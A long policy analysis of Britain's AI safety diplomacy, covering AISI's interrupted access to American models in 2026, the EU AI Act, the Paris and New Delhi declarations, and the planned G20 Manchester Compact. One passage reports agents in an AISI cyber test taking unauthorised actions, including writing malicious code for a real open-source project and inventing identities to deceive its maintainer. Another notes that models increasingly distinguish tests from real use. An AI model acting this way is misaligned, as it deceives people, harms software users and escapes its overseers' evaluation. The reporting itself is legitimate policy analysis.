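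It is less clear why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Anthropic released it on 1 September, and AISI would have needed it in August. The order can explain the missing test only if the White House had made its wishes known earlier.

Before 1 September, Anthropic had good reason to think that it needed American approval to send a new Mythos model abroad. In June the US government had imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, and it lifted the Fable 5 restrictions in July. In August CNBC reported that the US government had begun deciding which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called this voluntary and that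 CNBC's sources disagreed.

Two facts are evidence against a general American ban at that stage. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in early September. Ticong points out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic was restricting it to selected American organisations.

Timing could reconcile these facts. The White House asked companies to hold models back only until American agencies had finished. If the agencies reviewed GPT-6 Astra quickly, OpenAI would have had some days before the launch to give it to AISI. If they finished with Mythos 5.1 just before its launch date, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch to let AISI test it. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have refused AISI access, but it does mean that Anthropic chose its launch date over a British test.

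Anthropic may also have hesitated to send AISI its next model because Mythos 5 had just gone beyond the limits of an AISI test. In late July AISI ran 122 cyber tests with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that agents took. In one case an agent wrote malicious code for a genuine open-source project, then invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Concern about these incidents would explain a pause in cyber testing, but not why AISI could not test the next model's knowledge of biology.

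American restriction through the timetable is the most likely explanation for what happened in September as a whole. The evidence is strong for the second set of models but circumstantial for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could settle the question about that model by giving its reasons. Either way, the companies were complying with a request rather than a law, and because testing was voluntary, they were free to put the White House's wishes ahead of their promises to Britain.

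Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so American officials might see foreign institutes that want early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal shows that Britain can still negotiate, but McBride's reasoning applies to AISI whether or not Parliament passes a law.

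### Evidence from the European Union

The EU has the kind of law that Reynolds fears. Its AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe and lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. A code of practice sets out one way to comply, and most of the leading American developers signed it in 2025, although Meta refused.

The Act has not driven Anthropic out of the European market or ended outside testing of its models. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of the company's models in the European Economic Area. It also describes a compliance framework written to satisfy the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI transparency. As part of that framework, Anthropic brings in external evaluators, whose findings inform its launch decisions.

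The EU has done worse than Britain, however, at getting public bodies early access to models. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September 2026, after months of talks. AISI had finished its cyber tests of that model in July. An official worried about losing access could reasonably cite this difference.

But the law is only one possible reason for this. AISI had worked with Anthropic since 2024 and had more experience than ENISA of testing frontier models. ENISA deals with cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so those rules gave Anthropic no obvious reason to avoid working with it. The American export restrictions in June also made it harder to share the model with any foreign body.

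Mythos 5.1 allows a clearer comparison between Britain, which had no frontier AI law, and the EU, which had one. In mid-September neither AISI nor ENISA had the model, because of American policy or Anthropic's response to it. This is a single case, but it suggests that avoiding a law protects Britain's access less than ministers hope.

The EU evidence counts against one version of Reynolds's warning, that developers would abandon a large market because it has binding rules, though Britain's market is smaller and might be easier to leave. It is much less informative about the other version, that a regulator would endanger AISI's early access, which is what officials reportedly fear.

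### What a law would have changed in September

If Parliament had already banned the sale of frontier models that AISI had not tested, Anthropic could not have offered Fable 5.1 in Britain on 1 September. If the White House had still insisted on finishing its review first, Anthropic would probably have launched in the United States and made British customers wait, perhaps for a few weeks. The delay would have given British businesses a reason to complain to both governments, and Anthropic a commercial reason to ask the White House to hurry.

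The same law would have done little about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering it to British customers, so Britain could have blocked only the sales of Anthropic's other products. Yet this was the version AISI most needed to measure what the model could do without Fable's safeguards.

A law could also have made the talks harder. Narayan regained access by persuasion, and American officials might have been less willing to help a country that was threatening to block American products. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested on social media at the time that Britain would get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech. That is one person's opinion, but it shows how an American government could use an unrelated British law as a reason to withhold a model.

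### What companies say they would accept

OpenAI and Anthropic asked British lawmakers for regulation in October, as they had in Washington. They have been less clear about whether they would accept the British government having the power to demand unreleased models.

Anthropic refused Byrne's request for the full text of METR's study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, in a letter to his committee on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, said the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. White also said that Anthropic greatly valued its work with AISI, and pointed the committee to five principles for AI safety legislation by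 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, which include a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves.

That is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, since publishing the passages might speed up the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He said that the risk came from publication and that the company could show the report to MPs in confidence, and he gave it until 11 December to do so.

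The exchange shows the limits of cooperation, even by a company that wants AI laws and speaks warmly of AISI, although it concerned a document rather than a model. Anthropic opened its records to an evaluator it had chosen but declined to open them to the committee. Companies may be similarly reluctant to open their records to a regulator, since they would not have chosen it.

### What would settle the question

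Ministers could test their own claim by checking, for each major model since 2024, when AISI asked for it, when AISI received it, when American agencies finished their review and when the company released it. They would also need the same dates for public bodies in the EU.

If laws reduce testers' access to models, European testers should fall further behind AISI as the EU enforces its AI Act, even when American policy stays the same. If the White House is the main influence on access, AISI and its European counterparts should lose and regain it at about the same time, whatever their laws. The events of September fit the second pattern. The case for White House influence would be stronger if ENISA received Mythos 5.1 soon after the White House relented in October, and weaker if AISI got the model and ENISA did not.

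Even a full set of dates would leave some doubt, because AISI and ENISA differ in skill and reputation as well as in the laws around them. The most direct evidence would come from Britain, if Parliament passed a narrow duty to provide models for testing. Reynolds would be right if developers then began sending AISI models later, or with less information about the safeguards, while American policy had not changed, and wrong if AISI kept getting the same access as early as before.

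Without running that experiment, Byrne's committee could show the developers a draft clause and ask whether they would still send AISI unreleased models if it became law. The developers might exaggerate their objections to weaken the clause, but a written promise to keep cooperating would be hard to take back.

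## The refusal to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025

On 11 February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, the closing statement of the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The British government said the text was too weak on global governance and national security. If so, the refusal was a defence of the Bletchley agenda. Critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Donald Trump, who had returned to office three weeks earlier. They were accusing Britain of following Washington on AI long before the White House interrupted AISI's testing.

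### How France changed the subject

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Sunak had capped Bletchley at 100 people, from about 30 countries. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about adopting AI rather than managing its risks. The main themes were innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. Macron also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

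People who had come to discuss safety mostly did so away from the main event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers moved discussion of Yoshua Bengio's first full report to "a back room". Other groups hastily arranged presentations in hotels around the city on security threats and company safety frameworks. Many companies had written the frameworks they promised at Seoul, but CSIS notes that none presented one at the main event. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

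Starmer stayed away and Peter Kyle represented Britain, as LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best for British* (2025) reports.

The Prime Minister of Canada published the declaration with a list of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and Canada signed. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports 61 signatories, perhaps because Macron let countries add their names after the summit.

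Of the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, 22 are on the Canadian list. The missing six are Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Some of the six may not have taken part, but most of the Bletchley countries saw no conflict between the two declarations.

### What the signatories agreed

The declaration's full title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The signatories set themselves six priorities:

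- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation while avoiding the concentration of markets in a few companies
- using AI in ways that are good for jobs and growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

Founding members started a platform to support AI in the public interest, for example by sharing data and computing power. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and work. They also repeated an earlier promise to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel through the United Nations. They set no deadlines and placed no duties on AI companies.

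In a short passage on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. The declaration uses the word "risks" only once, where the signatories promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which covers problems such as convincing false content.

The difference from Bletchley is clear when the declaration is set beside the text that the UK government published in 2023.

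| Subject | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Paris declaration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A warning of catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control | No mention |
| National security | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | A wish for AI to be "secure", but no mention of attacks or weapons |
| Testing | A strong responsibility on frontier developers to test their systems, and a plan for governments to develop testing tools | No mention of testing frontier models, except indirectly through the earlier voluntary commitments |
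| Inclusion and sustainability | Support for inclusive AI, a narrower digital divide and the UN's development goals | The main subject, with new attention to AI's own energy use |

The government's complaint about national security was fair. Neither the Bletchley nor the Paris declaration contains the phrase "national security", but at Bletchley governments had named the fields in which a model could help an attacker. A note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) explains that the Paris text, like the texts of earlier summits, covers only civil uses of AI. That limit justifies leaving out military AI, but not hacking and biological weapons, which governments had discussed at Bletchley under the same limit.

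The complaint about governance was also fair, but it would have applied equally to Bletchley. The Paris signatories listed the work of the UN, the OECD, the G7 and several other bodies and said they wanted to avoid duplication, but did not decide which body should do what. The Bletchley summit had also relied on "existing international fora" and created no organisation.

Inclusion was not a new idea for Britain either, since the word "inclusive" appears six times in the Bletchley declaration.

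### The government's explanation

A government spokesperson said Britain "agreed with much of the leader's declaration", according to BBC News' *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But the spokesperson said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

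Downing Street's spokesperson described the problem differently, telling reporters that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). The reference to opportunity suggests that Britain had an objection unrelated to safety, perhaps that the text would hinder growth, but the spokesperson did not explain it.

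Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said that "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported this on the evening of the refusal in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. Clark's wording implies that ministers disliked something in the declaration, which would be odd if Britain's only problem was that it left too much out.

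Britain did sign two other documents connected with the summit, one on sustainability and one on cyber security. The first was probably the agreement behind the Coalition for Sustainable AI. Britain is a member of the coalition, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*. Data Center Dynamics reports that members made no binding or financial commitments.

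The cyber security document was probably *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a paper from France's cyber security agency, ANSSI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed it. The agencies recommended using risk assessments to decide how to protect AI systems and their supply chains, and wanted the discussion to continue after the summit.

American officials reportedly disliked the main declaration's references to the environment. Britain's decision to join the sustainability coalition is therefore good evidence that it was not copying every American objection, although it gave up very little by joining.

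### Refusal as a defence of the Bletchley agenda

Many people who cared about Bletchley's aims criticised the declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign it. Its co-founder Max Tegmark called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration" in a Taipei Times (2025) commentary. *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calling the idea of achieving safety through an open and inclusive process "completely meaningless".

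On this view, Britain refused to sign because it wanted the declaration to say more about the dangers of AI. CSIS reports that the United States objected to the emphasis on international institutions, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the US had also insisted on leaving out any reference to existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. If that is right, the two countries refused for opposite reasons.

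Kyle's own views fit this explanation. He had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs", a line Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes. That view would have given him good reason to find the Paris text inadequate.

But the government never made that argument. Its spokespeople talked about governance and national security and did not mention loss of control, catastrophic harm or model testing. Britain could also have signed the declaration and published a short statement about what the text lacked. Signing would not have cancelled anything agreed at Bletchley.

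The day before Britain refused to sign, the Ada Lovelace Institute called the declaration "not strong enough", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). Its director, Gaia Marcus, said the text failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits. Yet her colleague Michael Birtwistle told BBC News that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

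Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact thought refusing to sign the declaration would do more harm than its text. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he warned that Britain risked losing its "hard-won credibility as a world leader" in safe and trustworthy AI.

### Refusal as a way of staying close to Washington

Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". News of Britain's refusal came out a few hours later, but events over the previous fortnight show that the speech itself cannot have caused the decision.

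| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Date of a draft, later leaked, that is almost word for word the final text |
| 6 February | All EU governments approve the text |
| 10 February | Press reports say that the United States is unlikely to sign and that Britain will not sign |
| 10 February | Kyle says that Britain is "in negotiations" |
| 11 February | Vance speaks, and the summit ends without British or American signatures |

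Britain seems to have decided not to sign after the American position was known but before Vance spoke. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported on 10 February that the US was unlikely to accept the current draft, to which the Biden administration had contributed. Transformer had pointed to the same problem the week before, when it published the leaked draft.

Kyle's talk of negotiations is hard to assess. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU governments had already approved the text, so France could not have made a substantial change without asking them to approve it again. By 10 February Britain was probably deciding whether to sign rather than what the declaration would say.

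Downing Street denied that it had followed Trump. "This isn't about the US," its spokesperson said. The next day another minister, Alex Norris, said the government makes "decisions based on what's best for the British people". Neither statement is strong evidence, because a government that had followed Washington would have said much the same.

Downing Street also said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. This is hard to believe if taken literally. The press had been reporting American objections for at least a day, and the same article quotes Kyle, who had just described the US as an "unignorable force" with which Britain was engaging. The spokesperson may have meant only that the US had not formally explained its position.

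The industry's reaction gives some support to the suspicion about Washington. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, hoped it would preserve "opportunities to work closely with our US partners", and questioned how to balance care for the environment with the industry's need for energy. He did not praise ministers for seeking stronger words on safety. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered whether Britain was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Both were outsiders guessing at the government's motives, but they made the same guess despite their opposing views.

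Staying close to Washington may also have been a way to defend the Bletchley agenda. AISI had signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024, and ministers might reasonably have thought a vague declaration was not worth a quarrel that could endanger that partnership or AISI's access to American models. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at AISI, made a similar argument to Transformer before the summit. He said that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, and that if the Americans stayed out, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

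The weakness of the text probably explains why Britain suffered so little for refusing to sign. It does less to explain why Britain refused when Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which had also endorsed the Bletchley declaration's warnings, signed the same text. The American refusal seems a more likely reason, though no published document proves it.

### Whether Britain asked for stronger wording

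If Britain was defending the Bletchley agenda, it should have tried to get some of it into the declaration. Members of the House of Lords gave ministers several chances to show that they had tried.

On 12 February the government was asked in a written question whether it intended to suggest any amendments to the declaration. Lord Vallance, then a science minister, answered two weeks later that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team. He repeated the two official reasons for the refusal but did not mention amendments.

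In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details". In the same exchange (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was "going backwards" after Bletchley and Seoul. Vallance said it was not, and pointed to AISI's research and its links with similar bodies abroad. That was a reasonable defence of Britain's wider record on AI safety, but it did not explain the decision in Paris.

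The Conservative peer Lord Effingham raised the matter again in July. Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, sent him a letter that repeated the February explanation almost word for word. The government had still not given an example of what it wanted the declaration to say.

This does not prove that Britain made no proposals. Diplomats usually keep drafts private, and British officials could have asked for changes before 30 January. If they asked later, France accepted nothing substantial, because the text barely changed after that date. Still, ministers had a good reason to publish any proposal that France had rejected, because they could have answered most of their critics with one dated sentence on biological weapons or model testing.

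The British negotiating papers could settle the question. If officials pressed for wording on frontier risks in January and told France they would not sign without it, the government's explanation is right. If they were ready to sign until they learned that the Americans were not, or mainly tried to remove passages that Washington disliked, the critics are right. Officials' advice to Kyle in the days before the summit would be especially useful, because it should show how much weight they gave the American position.

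Britain's conduct at the next summit, in New Delhi in 2026, is another test of the reason for the refusal. If ministers refused in Paris because the text was too vague about security, they should have been reluctant to sign a similar text in New Delhi, even if the United States was willing to.

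## Britain's part in international AI safety after Paris

Britain and the United States both signed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Between the summits, Britain kept supporting the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and became coordinator of the network of national testing institutes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) called Britain a global leader in coordinating AI safety five months after it had refused to sign the Paris declaration. Burnham now wants to use that position to reach an international agreement through the G20.

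### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's group published its first full report on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and about 100 experts contributed. The experts divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. They also described the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is clear, which was familiar to British ministers.

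An annual report soon proved too slow, so the group issued two short updates in the autumn of 2025. The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable models. Two of its findings bear directly on AISI's work. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Several developers had also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

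Britain's part in the International AI Safety Report has been mostly practical. AISI provides the secretariat, which organises the writing and reviewing, while Bengio and the other writers decide what the report says. This part of the Bletchley agenda changed least under Labour, but it has lost some political support. The number of countries on the advisory panel fell from 30 to 29, and TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition. The science does not depend on American approval, but a shared assessment is less useful in negotiations if the country with most of the leading developers has not accepted it.

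### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had promised in Seoul, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The United States took the chair, and China was not a member.

Members run joint exercises to check whether they get the same result from the same model. Getting the same result is difficult because a model's score can change with the language of the test, the tools it may use or the number of attempts it gets. In a 2025 exercise testing AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. If institutes can agree on methods, a small country could rely on another's tests instead of repeating them.

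In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes the network's joint exercises well enough, but it suggests a narrower ambition, because members can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability without agreeing on what a government should do about it.

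As coordinator, Britain can influence which problems the members work on, but it cannot make them share models or publish results. The network also does not protect AISI if the US government asks American companies not to share their models abroad, as AISI learned in September 2026.

### What Britain signed in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit focused mainly on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan represented Britain. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration.

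The signatories arranged the text around seven themes, including access to computing, economic growth, skills, and secure and trusted AI. They supported several voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for making AI trustworthy. Like the Paris declaration, the text contained no duties for companies and no warning of catastrophic harm.

The New Delhi text differed from the Paris one mostly in emphasis. It gave less attention to international governance and more to growth, and treated energy largely as a matter of making AI more efficient. On security, the signatories recognised the value of voluntary, industry-led measures but did not discuss hacking or biological weapons. Companies also made new promises at the summit about publishing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These had little to do with the risk thresholds they had promised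 in Seoul.

| Summit declaration | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Ministers had said the Paris text did not deal adequately with national security, but a year later they signed one that was hardly stronger on the subject. That makes it more likely that the American position influenced them in Paris.

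The New Delhi declaration does not show whether Britain was following Washington, because its text differed from the Paris declaration in ways that could have satisfied both governments. It was friendlier to industry, and one of Downing Street's complaints in 2025 was that the Paris declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity". A declaration that Britain liked and Washington rejected would be a better test, but there has not been one.

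### The technology deal with the United States

During Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding that is not legally binding. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, lists its subjects as nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and models, and the alignment of AI policy and standards. The governments also promised that their testing institutes would work more closely together and exchange staff.

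Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. By December the United States had suspended the deal in a dispute over British food standards, the taxation of technology companies and online safety rules. The dispute did not concern the testing of frontier models.

Kirkwood cites a Financial Times report that talks on the deal restarted in February 2026, while talks on tax and online safety remained stalled. In October she described the revival as partial. By then some of the investment had been lost, including a project that OpenAI abandoned in April.

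The suspension seems to have done little harm to AISI. The institutes had their own agreement from April 2024, and AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the larger deal was still in doubt. Technical staff can evidently keep cooperating during a trade dispute, but a change in American security policy was more disruptive and interrupted AISI's access that September.

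### Whether closeness to Washington bought influence

Britain's renewed access to AI models for testing is the best evidence that good relations with Washington helped. The White House dropped its objection within weeks, after lobbying by Narayan. A government on worse terms with Washington might have waited much longer. According to the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), the decision signalled a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety.

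American officials who want to know what their own companies' models can do have a reason to keep British testers involved, because the US testing body has a much smaller budget than AISI. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US body's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. The body has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) claims more broadly that AISI gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy".

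Britain's closeness to the United States did not prevent the interruption. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico reported the White House's request to withhold models from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stated aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include foreign partners.

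Military cooperation was growing at the same time. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (23 September 2026) describes a new partnership between the two countries' defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems. The US government was willing to develop AI-enabled defences with Britain the same week it was keeping British testers away from unreleased models.

Britain's relationship with the United States also appears to limit what it is willing to regulate. *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reports that British diplomats assured Trump's officials, days before Burnham took office, that Burnham would not target American technology companies. The assurance was about technology policy in general, but a law for frontier developers would apply mainly to American companies, so it would be easy to present as a breach.

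Britain's digital services tax shows how this pressure works. It takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Kirkwood writes that Starmer's government almost cut the tax in return for lower tariffs. Trump has since threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and in August 2026 Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the British tax.

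Yet Britain has kept both the tax and its online safety rules despite American opposition, though this has somewhat hurt its trade talks. On this evidence, closeness to Washington helped Britain repair a rupture over testing, but it also gave ministers more to lose by passing a new law on frontier AI.

### How Burnham came to the G20 plan

In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe wrote that AI was not a priority for Burnham before he became prime minister. He found that Burnham's team was trying to fit it into their other plans, although the American decision to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable had alarmed policy thinkers in other countries. UnHerd (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the team wanted to move away from a "US-centric model" of AI policy. UnHerd asked whom Britain should turn to instead, given how far the United States and China dominate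 the field.

Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in Burnham's first week, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a harsher geopolitical environment. The G20 offered a way to address both. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, regardless of what Washington thinks of British policies, and the country holding the presidency sets much of the agenda.

Burnham announced at the United Nations in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports. He based Britain's claim to the role on its alliance with America, its ties to the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil. Hours earlier Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to restrain "super intelligence".

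AI safety had become the main aim of the presidency by 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee. He was responding to the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and to AISI's letter on the risk of losing control. He told MPs he was surprised by how quickly the issue had grown. The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarises a Politico analysis reporting that some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked that remark on WhatsApp. They presumably thought he should have expected it.

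### The four guardrails of the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree the compact at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
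3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Governments would have to turn these aims into something they could check. That is easiest for the second, because countries could agree on what counts as an incident, how many hours a developer has to report it and which authority receives the report. For the third, they would have to settle harder questions, such as who chooses the experts and whether they see a model before its release.

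The first guardrail is the most important to Burnham, who said humans must keep control "at every level" of AI development. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, as AISI had just warned him. Governments could require developers to keep logs, limit what an agent can access and show that they can shut it down, but a developer that did all of this might still lose control of a sufficiently capable system.

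The fourth is so broad that almost any government could sign it. Its one difficult demand is in the part about misuse, which, if read strictly, would restrict the open-weight releases that many Chinese developers rely on.

AISI is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. According to Enikos, Britain's first task in the presidency will be to get agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. Starting there makes sense because engineers from rival countries can often agree on how to test a technology before their leaders agree on who should be allowed to build it.

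Burnham has also offered AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. A government without a testing institute could ask AISI to train its officials, help it run evaluations or explain how a new model might affect its hospitals and power stations. This could win support for the compact among countries that would otherwise gain little from it. But AISI could not share everything it has, because companies lend it unreleased models in confidence and the US government has shown that it cares which foreigners see them.

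### How the compact compares with Bletchley

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Manchester Compact, as planned for November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 countries and the EU, invited by Britain | The G20, whose membership Britain does not choose |
| Subject | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control | Human control above all, with transparency, outside checks and public benefit |
| Enforceability | No penalties | No penalties announced |
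| Place of companies | Attended, and endorsed a plan for testing | Consulted by Burnham and asked to cooperate; no announced role as signatories |

Sunak could invite governments that were likely to agree, but Burnham has to deal with the whole G20, including Russia, which did not sign at Bletchley. The group works by consensus, so any one member can block a text or insist on weakening it. But an agreement would carry the authority of leaders who meet every year, and later presidencies could return to it.

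China will take part in both cases. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that China's representative at Bletchley, Wu, called for developing countries to have more say and for AI to be available to the public "under open-source terms". China was therefore willing to discuss safety, but as part of a bargain about access. Apart from AISI's help, the Manchester guardrails offer less on access than either the Paris or the New Delhi declaration.

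Companies have a less central role than in 2023, when they endorsed the testing plan alongside governments. Burnham says AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments". Two days before his statement, he asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. He also planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. They can advise him, and any standards will need their engineers' knowledge, but only governments would sign.

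His model is apparently Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who used the 2009 London summit to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. Brown's example is encouraging about what a presidency can do, but he had better conditions. Banks had already failed, the American president wanted a deal, and most members had financial regulators who could carry out what the leaders agreed. Most members, including Britain, have no equivalent regulator for frontier AI.

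### Whether the G20 will agree

The US government was working against a plan of this kind before Burnham announced it. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported on 1 September that American officials would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. G20 ministers then backed the US-promoted Carolina Principles, which favour flexible governance over new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. China approved them too, according to *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026) in the newsletter Moveable Feed.

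So Burnham will be asking the group to go well beyond a position it took only months earlier. In a September post quoted by ABC News, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Butcher reports that Trump also presided over the signing of a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to regulate themselves.

There is some room for a deal. The compact, as announced, would not create an international regulator, so it does not directly contradict the American request. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, a requirement close to part of Burnham's second guardrail. An agreement on reporting therefore looks more achievable than one on independent checks.

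Burnham can take modest encouragement from the G20's history. Turobov (2025) examined nine years of its documents and found that members had cooperated on AI under successive presidencies, despite the rivalry between the United States and China. He attributes this partly to the G20 dealing with AI sector by sector and keeping it out of that rivalry. The Manchester Compact would bring AI into the rivalry, because the two countries are competing for control of the most powerful models.

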